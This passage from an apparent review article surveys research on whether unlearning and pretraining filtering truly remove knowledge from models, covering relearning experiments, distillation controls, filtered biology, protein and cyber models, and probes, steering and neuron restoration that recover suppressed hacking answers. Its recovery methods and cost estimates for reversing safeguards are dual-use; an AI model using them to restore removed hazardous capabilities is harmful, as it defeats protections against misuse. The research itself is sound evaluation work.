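To find out what makes related text effective, Hu and colleagues trained a model on lists of common English first names in which "Anthony" was repeatedly followed by "Mark". After unlearning, the model never produced the pair. They then retrained it on lists that stopped at "Anthony" and never contained "Mark". When the pair had occurred seven times in the original lists, the model produced it in every test after 17 updates. With three occurrences, it produced the pair in 23% of tests, and with one occurrence, it never did. Unlearning had made both names improbable but had left the link between them largely intact.

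They also tried other retraining texts:

| Retraining text | Tests in which the pair came back |
|---|---:|
| English text ending in "Anthony" | 100% |
| English women's names | 20% |
| Japanese text ending in "Anthony" | 9% |
| Gibberish | 9% |
| None | 0% |

Hu and colleagues conclude that related text works better than unrelated text. However, the Japanese text contained the name "Anthony" and did no better than gibberish. The name seems to have helped only when it appeared in its familiar surroundings.

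### Shared sentence form

In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) argue that the form of the retraining text usually matters more than its subject. They first re-examined BLUR, a benchmark on which models had recovered more from text closer in topic to the forgotten material. BLUR's sets of text differed in size, so a single pass through a larger set gave the model more updates. Recovery also rose and fell during training, so the ranking of the sets depended on when it was measured. When the researchers gave each set the same number of updates and compared the best score from each run, most of the advantage of closely related text disappeared. In the Harry Potter test, the meaningless filler text "Lorem ipsum" worked about as well as text about Harry Potter.

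They then separated the effect of a question's form from that of its subject. They made a model forget ten TOFU authors and tested whether it could give an author's full name from the author's birthplace and date of birth. One retraining set contained other questions about the same authors. The second contained questions in the same form as the test, but about authors the model had not been made to forget. The second set had an average similarity of 0.45 to the test questions, compared with 0.23 for the first, on a scale where 1 means identical text.

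With all three unlearning methods, retraining on the set about other authors brought back more names than retraining on the set about the same authors. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, the set about other authors restored names within a few updates, while the set about the same authors restored none, even though it contained the names in the test. For example, one of its answers stated that Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, and the test asked for the name of an author born there.

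Yoon and colleagues attribute this to unlearning having suppressed a repeated phrase more than the names themselves. The answers to the full-name questions began with nearly the same phrase, "The full name of the author is", followed by a different name each time. Gradient ascent lowers the probability of every word in an answer, and because the phrase recurred across answers, the loss on it rose faster than the loss on the names. Training on other authors made the phrase probable again, and the model then produced the names.

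Hu and colleagues compare recovery from related text to jogging someone's memory, as when talk of Harry and Ron brings Hermione to mind. In Yoon and colleagues' account, the model had instead lost its way of beginning the answer more than the answer itself. That is still retention, and the evidence for it is rather good, since one author's name reveals nothing about another's. But it makes the amount a text recovers a poor measure of how closely the model associates that text with the lost facts. A tester who tried only text on the same subject could also wrongly conclude that the facts were gone. In Deeb and Roger's test, T and V share a question format, which may partly explain why training on T recovers so much.

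One remedy is to vary the wording of the forget set. When Yoon and colleagues had GPT-4o rephrase the questions before unlearning, the model suppressed phrases and names about equally. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, retraining no longer brought the names back, and the model kept more of its knowledge of other authors. This is an improvement, but it doesn't yet show that the names were removed, because the rephrasing had lowered the similarity between the forget set and the retraining text from 0.45 to 0.22. Retraining on a different text might still bring the names back.

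### Making relearning harder

Developers of newer methods accept that older ones leave knowledge behind, and they try to change the weights more thoroughly. Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025), in *From Dormant to Deleted*, studied this problem in image classifiers small enough that they could retrain a control from scratch. They made a network unlearn unusual pictures of airplanes, which lowered its accuracy on them to about 50%. Then they trained it further on the retain set, which contained none of the forgotten pictures. With many unlearning methods, accuracy on the forgotten pictures rose to nearly 100%. The control, which had never seen those pictures, stayed at 50% after the same training.

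This is some of the clearest evidence of retention after unlearning, because the control rules out the possibility that the network learned to recognize the forgotten pictures from the other ones. The test needed unusual pictures because a network can recognize a typical airplane without having seen that particular picture. With typical airplanes, the unlearned networks and the control behaved alike. Siddiqui and colleagues argue that a similar problem makes such tests harder to interpret in language models, which can infer a good deal that they were never taught, so a recovered answer doesn't always mean that unlearning failed.

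Networks resisted recovery best when their weights had moved furthest from their original values. They also resisted better when performance broke down somewhere on the straight line between their old and new weights. If performance holds along that line, the unlearned network is in a sense still in the same region as the original, and ordinary training can easily return it to its earlier behavior. Siddiqui and colleagues therefore added a term to the unlearning objective that rewards distance from the original weights, an approach called weight-space regularization. Networks unlearned this way resisted recovery much better than those unlearned with methods that work on a network's outputs or internal activity.

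It is unclear how far this applies to large language models. *Distance Is Not Enough* found that it also matters which weights move. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) describes a related technique that repeatedly blends the weights with random starting values. After enough repetitions, the weights would resemble those of an untrained network. This would remove the forget set but also everything else the model learned, so a useful version has to stop much earlier.

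Das and Roy (2026), in *Where, What, and How to Forget*, try to make unlearning more selective. Their method, LOCUS, compares a model's internal activity on hazardous prompts with its activity on closely matched harmless ones. It swaps activity between the two to find the parts of the model that most affect the hazardous answers. It then removes the patterns that distinguish the hazardous prompts, except where they overlap with patterns needed for other tasks, and continues the unlearning only in the parts it found.

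In an eight-billion-parameter model, LOCUS lowered average accuracy on WMDP from 62.1% to 38.9% and kept 95.8% of general performance. Gradient ascent lowered accuracy to a similar 39.8% but kept only 87.4% of general performance. Guessing gives about 25%, so the LOCUS-treated model still had more than a third of its original margin over guessing before any attempt to recover the rest.

Das and Roy then tried to reverse several unlearning methods, starting each from a model with about 40% accuracy. Accuracy rose with every method, both when they edited the model's internal activity and when they retrained it on the hazardous subject. It generally rose more slowly with LOCUS, but they describe the recovery as "delayed rather than prevented" and claim only that LOCUS is more resistant to reversal, not that it permanently deletes the knowledge.

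Slower recovery is useful to a developer who publishes weights, because it makes misuse take more effort. But it is ambiguous evidence about whether the model still stores the target knowledge unless the experiment includes a control model that was never trained on it. Even if the unlearned model relearned more slowly than the control, the method might only have made learning harder without removing the old knowledge.

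### Working out an unlearned algorithm again

A model may also recover lost knowledge by reasoning. It could not deduce a random person's birthday, but a capable model might rediscover a method for finding the shortest route through a network. Its correct answers would then not have to come from stored knowledge or new training.

In *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026) made three fairly small models unlearn ten classic algorithms, one at a time, using reinforcement learning that rewarded readable answers with no sign of the algorithm. Afterwards, on average, 96–100% of the models' test responses revealed nothing about the algorithm, and the models remained reasonably good at mathematics and programming.

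They then set each model a programming problem that called for the missing algorithm. A solution counted only if it passed every test within limits on time and memory, which ruled out slower, more obvious methods. The model could run code, and when it failed, a copy of the same unlearned model commented on the error. Each model made 128 attempts per algorithm at each of three hint levels: no hint, a general hint about the approach, and a step-by-step description. These are the success rates of the best model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, for some of the algorithms:

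| Algorithm | Purpose | No hint | General hint | Step-by-step |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Euclid | Greatest common divisor | 64.8% | 97.7% | 100% |
| Dijkstra | Shortest routes | 22.7% | 83.6% | 98.4% |
| Moore | Majority vote | 0% | 87.5% | 100% |
| Knuth–Morris–Pratt | Finding text in a longer text | 0% | 10.2% | 18.0% |
| Strassen | Fast matrix multiplication | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average of all ten | | 21.8% | 48.5% | 80.9% |

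One of the three models succeeded at least once on five of the ten algorithms without a hint, on seven with a general hint and on nine with step-by-step help. The other two models averaged 3.9% and 0.2% without a hint. A step-by-step description largely supplies the algorithm, so success with one mostly shows that the model can turn a description into code. Even the version without a hint states how fast the solution must be, which narrows the search.

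The results without hints could reflect either reinvention or retention. In one successful run, the model tried several slower methods, corrected its mistakes, and arrived at something like Dijkstra's algorithm in the eleventh round. This looks like discovery, but a model trained not to reveal an algorithm could still have traces of it that steer it toward the right idea. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule this out. As a check, they distilled the unlearned model by training another model to imitate its outputs, and found that the same algorithms remained solvable without hints. This makes hidden knowledge a less likely explanation, though the outputs might carry some of it.

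If traces did help, the rates without hints overstate how often the model can rediscover an algorithm from nothing. The failures also don't show that the unlearning was complete, because a model that can't write Strassen's algorithm even when given the steps would probably fail whether or not its weights still held part of the algorithm. When Zhao and colleagues gave the model further reinforcement learning on the problem, along with the step-by-step description, it solved five of eight versions.

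Roger expects rediscovery to become a bigger limit on unlearning as models improve, because removing knowledge doesn't stop a model from deriving it again. For a developer worried about misuse, a rederived method may be as dangerous as a remembered one. Telling the two apart would require giving the same problems to an equally capable model trained without the algorithm.

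## Comparisons with models that never learned the material

Most retraining experiments lack an equally capable model that never had the material. With such a model, researchers can run the strongest test of retention. They take two models that behave alike, only one of which once had the capability, and give both the same further training. If the formerly capable model learns faster, the cause can't be related knowledge that both models share. It can't be a head start either, because the two begin with the same answers. (Zhou had to adjust for a head start by calculation, since the models that had once learned a fact still leaned towards it.)

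Siddiqui and colleagues came close to this design with image classifiers that started out about as accurate on the forgotten pictures as the control. But two models can be equally accurate and still assign different probabilities to the answers. A stricter version of the test makes all of these probabilities match.

### How identical answers can hide a difference

Networks with identical outputs can learn at different speeds because each update depends on the weights, and different weights can produce the same outputs. For example, suppose a network multiplies its input by two weights, $a$ and $b$. It learns to multiply by 5, with $a=1$ and $b=5$, and an unlearning method then sets $a$ to zero, so its output is always zero. A second network of the same form never learned the task and has $a=0$ and $b=0.1$, so its output is also always zero.

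Now train both for one update on the input 1 with the target 5. If the loss is half the squared error and the step size is 0.01, the update adds $0.01\times5b$ to $a$ and leaves $b$ alone:

| Network | $a$ after the update | $b$ | New output |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Once learned the task | 0.25 | 5 | 1.25 |
| Never learned it | 0.005 | 0.1 | 0.0005 |

The first network has gone a quarter of the way to the target in one step, while the second has barely moved. But $b$ would be just as useful if it had grown to 5 while the network learned something else, so the control needs the same training except on the material itself.

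### The distillation experiment

Lee, Foote and colleagues ran this test on small language models (*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, 2025). They trained one model with about 100 million weights on a billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English and a billion of Korean. They trained a second model of the same design on only the English, as a control that had never learned Korean.

They then used distillation, training the bilingual model to copy the control's predictions on both English and Korean text. At each point in a text, this training reduced the quantity

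$$D=\sum_w p(w)\,\ln\frac{p(w)}{q(w)},$$

where $p(w)$ is the probability that the control gives to $w$ as the next token and $q(w)$ is the probability that the copying model gives to it. $D$ is zero only if the two agree on every possible token. By the end it was close to zero, so the formerly bilingual model predicted Korean about as badly as a model that had never seen any.

A third model started from random weights and copied the control in the same way. Lee and colleagues then trained all three on Korean for 500 updates. The formerly bilingual model learned it significantly faster than the control did, while the third model learned at nearly the same speed as the control. The formerly bilingual model was faster at all ten step sizes they tried, so the result doesn't depend on a particular step size.

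The same pattern appeared in arithmetic. A model with about 300 million weights learned all four operations, while its control learned only addition and subtraction and was trained on more English text instead. After the first model was trained to imitate the control, it relearned multiplication and division faster than either the control or a new model trained to imitate the control learned them.

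This is strong evidence of retention. The model matched the outputs of one never trained on Korean almost perfectly, which is the usual goal of unlearning, but still kept something that made Korean easier to learn. Training it to copy the control's predictions exposed it to a lot of Korean text, but that does not explain the advantage, because the fresh copy had the same exposure and gained no such advantage.

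The formerly bilingual model matched the English-only control closely but not exactly, and Lee and colleagues checked the match on the kinds of text they had used for the copying. The formerly bilingual model had also had more training in total, which might make a network quicker to learn any new language. A model that first learned English and Finnish, for example, and then copied the English-only control would show how much this matters. Plantinga and colleagues used a similar control for speech recognition, and the original language still had an advantage. In the arithmetic experiment, the two original models had trained for the same number of updates, but the formerly capable one then had a second round of training while copying.

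### Copying into a fresh network

The fresh copy's slow learning suggests a way to remove a capability, which is to train a network from random weights to imitate the unlearned model's outputs. The new network can learn only what those outputs reveal. If the unlearned model still stores Korean in its weights but its outputs don't show it, the new network shouldn't learn Korean.

Developers who want to use this method usually lack a model that never learned the material, so Lee and colleagues tested whether copying an ordinary unlearned model would do. They used gradient difference, RMU and a method that trains the model to treat every possible next token as equally likely. This last method raised the loss on Korean from about 3.5 to about 12, while gradient difference raised it to more than 30, far worse than blind guessing. Models treated only with unlearning still relearned quickly. New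 models trained to copy them relearned much more slowly, in some cases nearly as slowly as the control.

The method worked less well when RMU had worked poorly. The copy can learn any capability that the unlearned model still shows. After RMU, the arithmetic model got 62% of additions and subtractions right and 6.8% of multiplications and divisions, compared with 80% and 1.3% after the equal-probability method.

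Training a large model again from random weights is expensive. As a cheaper alternative, Lee and colleagues damaged the unlearned model's weights and then repaired the damaged model by training it to copy the undamaged one. They call this method UNDO. The damage follows the formula

$$\theta_{\text{damaged}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}}+\alpha\beta N,$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $N$ for a set of random starting weights, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for the amounts of damage and noise. If $\alpha$ is zero, nothing changes, and if both are 1, the result is a new random network. With $\alpha=0.6$ and $\beta=0.1$, the model keeps 40% of each weight and gains a little noise.

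Damaging the model more made relearning slower but increased the computing needed to repair it. At the strongest setting, the repaired model resisted relearning as well as a model retrained from scratch without the material, and producing it took 60–80% as much computing. It also required labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas perfect filtering requires sorting all of it.

UNDO's results were weaker on an existing model. Lee and colleagues applied it to Gemma 2 2B, a Google model with about two billion weights, and tested the model on WMDP. UNDO slowed relearning, but the model's MMLU scores were 4.88% lower on average, and some other methods offered a similar balance between resistance and general knowledge. Lee and colleagues think the repair was too short, because it used only 0.015% as much text as the original pretraining. Because they started with an existing model,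 they also had no version that had never learned the material, so the slower relearning is weaker evidence about how much the model retained.

### Leaving material out of pretraining

Filtering pretraining data creates a kind of never-trained model at a much larger scale. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. One trained on unfiltered text, while others trained on text filtered to remove documents related to dangerous uses of biology. Every model trained on 550 billion tokens, so the filtered models had the same amount of training as the unfiltered one. The filtered models did badly on questions about the removed subject but as well as the unfiltered model on unrelated ones.

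O'Brien and colleagues then trained the models further on the removed subject. The filtered models resisted this training for up to 10,000 updates and 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as unfiltered models whose safeguards were added after pretraining by methods that suppress or scramble what the model has learned. Most of that difference is probably due to the unfiltered models retaining the subject despite their safeguards.

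The comparison is less controlled than the distillation experiment because O'Brien and colleagues did not match the models' outputs before the further training. Filters are also imprecise, and they preferred to remove too much rather than too little. Their stronger filter removed more than 8% of all documents. If a control also lacks some related biology, it will take longer to learn the missing subject than a control that lacks only that subject, so the model compared with it will seem to have retained more than it did.

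If a filter removes too little, using the filtered model as a control makes another model's retention look smaller than it was. In an experiment at Anthropic, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from a model's pretraining data. This reduced the model's above-chance accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities by a third. The filtered model could still answer many of the questions, either because the filter had missed some documents or because the model could work out the answers.

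O'Brien and colleagues also found that filtered models could use the missing information when the prompt or a search tool supplied it. A model trained without certain facts can still learn the general skill of reading and applying information it is given.

### Filtering single tokens

Filters usually accept or reject whole documents, but an article on another subject may contain two sentences about medicine. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) compared removing documents with removing individual tokens, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. The models had 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. Token filtering weakened medical ability as much as document filtering did, with less damage to ability in biology. The largest token-filtered models scored about as well as guessing on two sets of medical exam questions.

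Rathi and Radford measured the effect of filtering by how much compute an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as well as a filtered one. Matching their largest token-filtered model would take less than 1/7,000 of the compute that model had used. For document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30.

These figures measure how little medicine the models learned in pretraining, not how much further training a filtered model would need to learn it. That amount could be quite small if the model already has most of the supporting knowledge. In a separate test, Rathi and Radford found token filtering ten times more resistant to fine-tuning than a leading unlearning method. But that test compares a filtered model with a model whose knowledge was suppressed, so it doesn't establish how fast a filtered model learns in absolute terms.

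### Suppression during pretraining

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) measured this directly, again with medicine as the stand-in. They ranked the pretraining documents by medical content and removed the top ones, which made up 20% of all tokens. After pretraining, they fine-tuned the models on PubMed, a collection of medical research texts, and counted how many tokens each model needed before it predicted other PubMed text as well as the unfiltered model did without fine-tuning.

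| Treatment | Tokens needed, 113 million weights | Tokens needed, 1.03 billion weights |
|---|---:|---:|
| Document filtering | 130,000 | 100,000 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 170,000 | 150,000 |
| Token filtering | 160,000 | 230,000 |
| Document filtering with suppression | 390,000 | 2,090,000 |

The largest filtered model had trained on about 20 billion tokens, and it caught up with the unfiltered model after 100,000 more. Retention of the removed documents can't explain this, because the filtered model had never trained on them. It had already learned English, biology and presumably some medicine that the filter missed, so it had little left to learn. The unfiltered model's performance may also have been easy to match, because fine-tuning on PubMed teaches the style of medical papers as well as their content, and the unfiltered model had no such fine-tuning.

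For the last row of the table, Glarou and Jaggi used some of the removed documents to push the model away from medicine, making one gradient-ascent update on medical text after every 50 ordinary updates. Gradient ascent tends to ruin a finished model, but it had little effect on general performance when spread through pretraining. It did some harm to performance on biology, the closest subject that the model was supposed to keep. The largest model then needed about 20 times as many PubMed tokens as it did with filtering alone, while the smallest needed three times as many.

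With the filtered model as the control, the suppressed model's savings are about −1,900%. This figure reflects how hard the model's weights have become to train on medicine rather than how much medicine it remembers. An unlearned model that still stored the material could become hard to train in the same way.

### Protein models

In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) tested filtering in models that treat a protein as a string of letters and learn to predict hidden letters. Scientists also use such models to estimate the effects of mutations. The team trained models with 8 million to 3 billion weights on data with and without viral proteins.

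Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral proteins but left their predictions of other proteins almost unchanged. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models grew with model size because the unfiltered models gained more from being larger.

The effect did not last when Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned the filtered models on the viral proteins they had left out. Even the largest model caught up with its unfiltered counterpart for \$47–79 of computing. Fine-tuning it took less than 0.5% as many tokens as its original training, but this percentage doesn't measure savings because the original training covered all kinds of proteins. In later tests, the recovered model performed almost the same as the unfiltered one.

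Maiwald and colleagues also express the resistance that O'Brien and colleagues had found as a cost. They give the amount of further training as 305 million tokens and estimate that one such run would cost less than \$100 for somebody who already had suitable text. Filtering can therefore be cheap to reverse even when it is much harder to reverse than other safeguards. This matters because developers have sometimes cited filtering as a justification for publishing a model's weights, according to the AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026).

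Larger protein models needed more training to recover. They improved more with each update, but they had a wider gap to close. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiment, by contrast, larger models needed slightly fewer tokens to reverse document filtering. It is hard to say which trend would hold for much larger models, because Maiwald and colleagues trained each model only once and the two experiments differ in material and measure of recovery.

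### Fast learning without retention

The protein study also shows that a model can improve on material it neither retained nor was later trained on. Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned the largest filtered model to predict the effects of mutations, using only non-viral proteins. Its average score on viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking of the mutations. This increase closed 63% of the gap to the unfiltered model's original score.

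But the unfiltered model also improved with the same fine-tuning. The gap shrank only from about 0.12 to 0.09, so most of the disadvantage from filtering remained. Someone who had fine-tuned only the filtered model would have concluded that most of the missing ability had returned. Giving both models the same further training avoids this mistake.

*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* likewise reports that biological models can quickly acquire some of the knowledge that filters excluded. It adds that what the models learned from permitted data may already contain useful signals. This is similar to the case where the two-weight network has a large $b$ that came from another task.

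Fast learning after unlearning is weak evidence that a model retained the material unless a comparable model that never had it learns much more slowly. The distillation experiment is convincing because Lee and colleagues made that comparison, and because before relearning, both the control and the fresh copy gave nearly the same answers as the formerly capable model.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot, a Chinese AI lab, used filtering on a model it released in October 2026. It removed material related to cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, so that people who downloaded the weights would get a less capable hacking tool. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results of Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws:

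| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---:|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |

The version with the extra material gained 57.2 percentage points over K3. The released version, without the material that Moonshot removed, gained 47.7, about five sixths as much. Much of that gain probably came from general progress in programming, since someone who understands software well can also find its flaws.

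Neither version of K3.1 Pro is a control that was never trained on the material. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model has the same base as K3 and differs mainly in its later training, which included much more reinforcement learning. Removing material from this later stage can't have removed anything the base had already learned about hacking. K3 may have stored more than its 33.3% result suggests, and the additional training may have made that knowledge easier to use, as reinforcement learning often does.

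The 9.5-point difference therefore measures what the removed material would have added to the later training, not how much the released model knows about hacking or how quickly it could learn the rest. To find out how much of the released model's score depends on material the base model learned in pretraining, Moonshot would have to pretrain its model of nearly three trillion weights again without that material, then repeat the same later training.

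## Evidence from inside the network

A control model that was never trained on the capability requires a second pretraining run, which few people can afford for a large model. Researchers who have the weights can also look for the lost capability inside the original model, either by reading its internal activity or by changing that activity and seeing whether the answers change.

### Probes, steering and restored neurons

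A language model keeps a list of numbers for each word or piece of a word it reads. Each layer adds to these numbers, and the model turns the final list into probabilities for the next word. In a model with eight billion weights, the list typically has about 4,000 entries.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read something from this list. The simplest kind, a linear probe, calculates

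$$\text{score}=w\cdot h+b,$$

where $h$ is the list. It multiplies each entry by its own number in $w$, adds up the results and then adds $b$. A score above zero might count as "true" and one below zero as "false". Training the probe adjusts only $w$ and $b$, so the network stays as it was.

Steering changes the list $h$ while the model is running. Researchers choose a direction, which is another list of the same length, and add a multiple of it to $h$ or subtract one. They often find the direction by averaging the activity in each of two conditions and taking the difference between the averages.

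Researchers can also set chosen neurons back to an earlier state. A neuron here is a unit within a layer. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, explain that it adds its activation times one fixed vector to the running list:

$$h_{\text{new}}=h+a\,v.$$

The activation $a$ depends on the text, but $v$ does not, so each neuron works like a steering direction that certain texts switch on. If an unlearning method hid some answers by changing a few neurons, restoring those neurons to their original state should bring the answers back.

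### Representations that outlast performance

Davari, Asadi and colleagues (2022), in *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning*, studied image classifiers that learned one task after another. A classifier's last layer turns internal activity into a choice of class. If later training shifts that activity, the old last layer no longer fits it, and accuracy on the old task falls even if the activity still distinguishes the classes well. Davari and colleagues therefore fitted the best linear probe for an old task before and after each new one, and measured how much the probe's accuracy fell. The fall was often small, even in networks without protection against forgetting. In long sequences of tasks, these networks sometimes did about as well on this measure as protected networks.

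Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, used small transformers and artificial tasks to study how fine-tuning affects a skill a model already has. They compiled some of the models from a written program, so they knew exactly how the weights performed the task. Fine-tuning rarely changed the underlying skill. It usually added a small amount of processing on top, which they called a wrapper. Removing a small number of weights could restore the old behavior, as could a few updates on a task that needed the old skill.

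### What a probe learns for itself

Davari and colleagues trained their probes on labeled pictures from the old task, so some of the probes' accuracy came from those labels. A network that has never seen an airplane may still detect edges and shapes well enough for a probe to learn to recognize airplanes from them. If a probe reaches 80% on a network that once learned the task and 75% on a control network that never did, the earlier training accounts for only 5 points. Without the control, a small drop in probe accuracy may only mean that the network kept its general visual features.

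A probe can also memorize its training labels. With 4,096 entries in the list, a linear probe can fit almost any set of yes-or-no labels for up to 4,097 examples, even random ones. So researchers have to test it on examples it hasn't trained on. For facts, the test examples also have to be independent of the training examples, as in Deeb and Roger's retraining test.

Even then, the network may not use what the probe finds. Suppose a network's activity consists of two numbers, $h_1$ and $h_2$, and its output depends only on $h_1$. A probe could read the right answer perfectly from $h_2$, even though changing $h_2$ would never change the output. If earlier training put the answer there, the information has survived. But the output may not have depended on $h_2$ even when the network used to answer correctly, in which case the probe has found a by-product and provides little evidence about the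 old capability.

A failed probe is at least as hard to interpret. Suppose the answer is "yes" when $h_1$ and $h_2$ have the same sign and "no" when they don't. A linear probe can get at most three of the four sign combinations right, however many examples it trains on, but a probe with one more layer can get all four. A probe can also fail because researchers attached it to the wrong layer or the wrong word.

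### Ranking answers instead of choosing letters

Shone and Dunlap checked public models that had been trained to unlearn hacking knowledge, and they did so without training a probe. They used the 1,987 cybersecurity questions in WMDP, which are separate from the texts that the unlearning methods trained on. Dunlap works at Anthropic, and Shone did the research in its fellowship program.

A Chinese press report on the study, 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), gives results for 23 unlearned models. Some did little better than guessing on the usual test, in which a model sees four lettered options and picks a letter. Shone and Dunlap then removed the letters and compared the probabilities each model gave to the text of each answer. In 14 of the 23 models, the right answer was still the most probable on most of the questions the model had answered correctly before unlearning.

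To answer a multiple-choice question by letter, a model has to match what it knows to one of the options and then produce that option's letter. Unlearning can break this extra step while leaving the knowledge intact. For example, a damaged model might assign "Canberra" a higher probability than "Sydney" as the capital of Australia and still pick Sydney's letter.

The 14 models show that letter scores can badly overstate removal, but the count is only a rough guide to how much knowledge survived. The comparison lacks a never-trained control and covers only questions the models used to get right, which probably include many of the easy ones.

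### Two ways to hide an answer

Some of the models behaved as if text about cybersecurity activated a hidden switch that disrupted their internal calculations. Shone and Dunlap compare this to a backdoor, a behavior that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. According to 新智元, the methods that looked most successful on the letter test seem to work this way. The result resembles what RMU's objective rewards.

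Gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO and TAR (a method designed to withstand later fine-tuning) instead suppressed the right answer near the output, after it seemed to have formed partway through the layers. These methods had strengthened neurons that were already active on every kind of text. Most methods made these neurons 3 to 50 times as active, while TAR made some of them hundreds of times as active.

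Shone and Dunlap then tried to recover the hidden answers. In several models, they reset a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their state before unlearning, and some of the suppressed answers ranked first again. In models treated with two other methods, K-FADE and CUT, unlearning had shifted the activity on cybersecurity questions in a common direction. Removing that direction raised the share of questions on which the right answer ranked first from 32–47% to 72–84%.

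Models at 32–47% were presumably among the nine that failed the ranking test. On that test alone, they would have seemed much more likely than the other 14 to have had the capability erased. But a single change to their activity showed that most of the right answers were still available.

Restoring neurons gives weaker evidence than removing the direction, because the restored neurons come from the original model and could carry some of its knowledge, though probably not much. In a companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) measured how many neurons they had to switch off to make a model get a fact wrong. For 15 of 18 facts, the number was between 44 and 273, as 新智元 reports. If a single fact is spread this widely, a few dozen neurons are unlikely to contain the answers to a whole series of questions.

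The companion study also suggests how a model behaves when a fact is missing. After the researchers interfered with neurons that helped a model recall that Gabriel García Márquez wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, the model named another Latin American writer, Jorge Luis Borges, apparently relying on the remaining clues. A model that had really lost its hacking knowledge might make many similar, plausible mistakes.

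Erasing one subject cleanly may be difficult because the same neuron can serve unrelated subjects. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one neuron adds the word "John" both for questions about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for questions about the author of the fourth Gospel. Removing that neuron to erase knowledge of password cracking would also weaken the model's recall of the Bible.

These studies extend Jain and colleagues' idea to much larger models. Shone and Dunlap also found that fine-tuning reuses the functions that neurons acquired in pretraining, which is consistent with new behavior being built on old skills. However, the hidden-switch models show that the added processing can disrupt the calculation before an answer forms, rather than acting only as a thin layer near the output. A probe or a ranking test may then find little of the capability, even though undoing the disruption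 would restore a good deal of it.

### One direction in five languages

In *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026) tested steering on TOFU's invented authors. They translated the questions from English into Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish, and fine-tuned copies of Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma2-9B in one language at a time. They then made the copies unlearn two of the 200 authors, mainly by training them to prefer "I don't know" to the true answer. A separate language model judged whether each response meant the same as the right answer. This avoids the problem with Gupta and colleagues' multilingual test, which counted shared words.

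Unlearning in English often damaged answers in other languages. These are the scores for Qwen on the authors it was meant to forget:

| Language in which the model learned the authors | Score in English, before | Score in that language, before | Score in that language, after unlearning in English |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| English | 93 | 93 | 3 |
| Chinese | 8 | 82 | 82 |
| German | 16 | 90 | 49 |
| Russian | 12 | 95 | 85 |
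| Turkish | 11 | 99 | 44 |

The Turkish row at first seems odd because unlearning in English lowered the model's Turkish score by 55 points, even though the model could hardly answer in English. Xiang and colleagues suggest that it converts questions in any language into a shared internal form, finds the answer there, and has trouble only expressing it in some languages. In support of this, the copy that had learned about the authors in English scored 11 on German questions, but its score rose by 61 points when the prompt told it to answer them in English.

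The researchers then compared internal activity before and after unlearning. The activity stayed similar through the early and middle layers and diverged mainly in the later ones, which suggests that unlearning interfered more with expressing the answer than with finding it. The researchers caution that similar activity doesn't prove a model is retrieving the same facts.

Xiang and colleagues also compared the unlearned models with the base model, which had never been trained on the authors being unlearned. Its activity clearly differed from theirs, starting in the earliest layers, and unlearning hadn't moved them back towards it. They take this as a sign of suppression. But the base model had not been trained on the other 198 authors either, so some of the difference must come from them. A model fine-tuned only on those 198 would have been a better control.

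The steering experiment is more convincing. To find a direction, Xiang and colleagues made a copy of the pre-unlearning model forget other authors, whom the main unlearned model was supposed to remember. They averaged the resulting change in activity over English questions about those authors, then subtracted this average from the main unlearned model's activity while it answered questions about the two authors it had been made to forget.

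This recovered about 50% of the lost knowledge in Qwen and 90% in Gemma. The direction came only from English questions but also recovered some answers in the other four languages, especially Chinese. A direction from Chinese questions worked about as well. Xiang and colleagues saw the same pattern after unlearning with gradient ascent and NPO.

As a baseline, the researchers pushed the activity equally hard in random directions. This also recovered some answers, but far fewer and less consistently. They think a large enough random push partly weakens the suppression. A random direction contains no information about the authors, so even these small gains may reflect retention. But a model that stops saying "I don't know" will start guessing, and some guesses will be right. Steering the never-taught control in the same way would show how many correct answers to expect from guessing.

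The figures of 50% and 90% are upper bounds. Xiang and colleagues chose the strength of push that worked best on the forgotten authors themselves, because they wanted to know the worst an attacker could achieve. They used the same settings for the random directions, which might have done a little better with settings chosen for them. The method requires the earlier model, as does Palit and colleagues' edit to the weights.

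### Why a changed answer is stronger evidence

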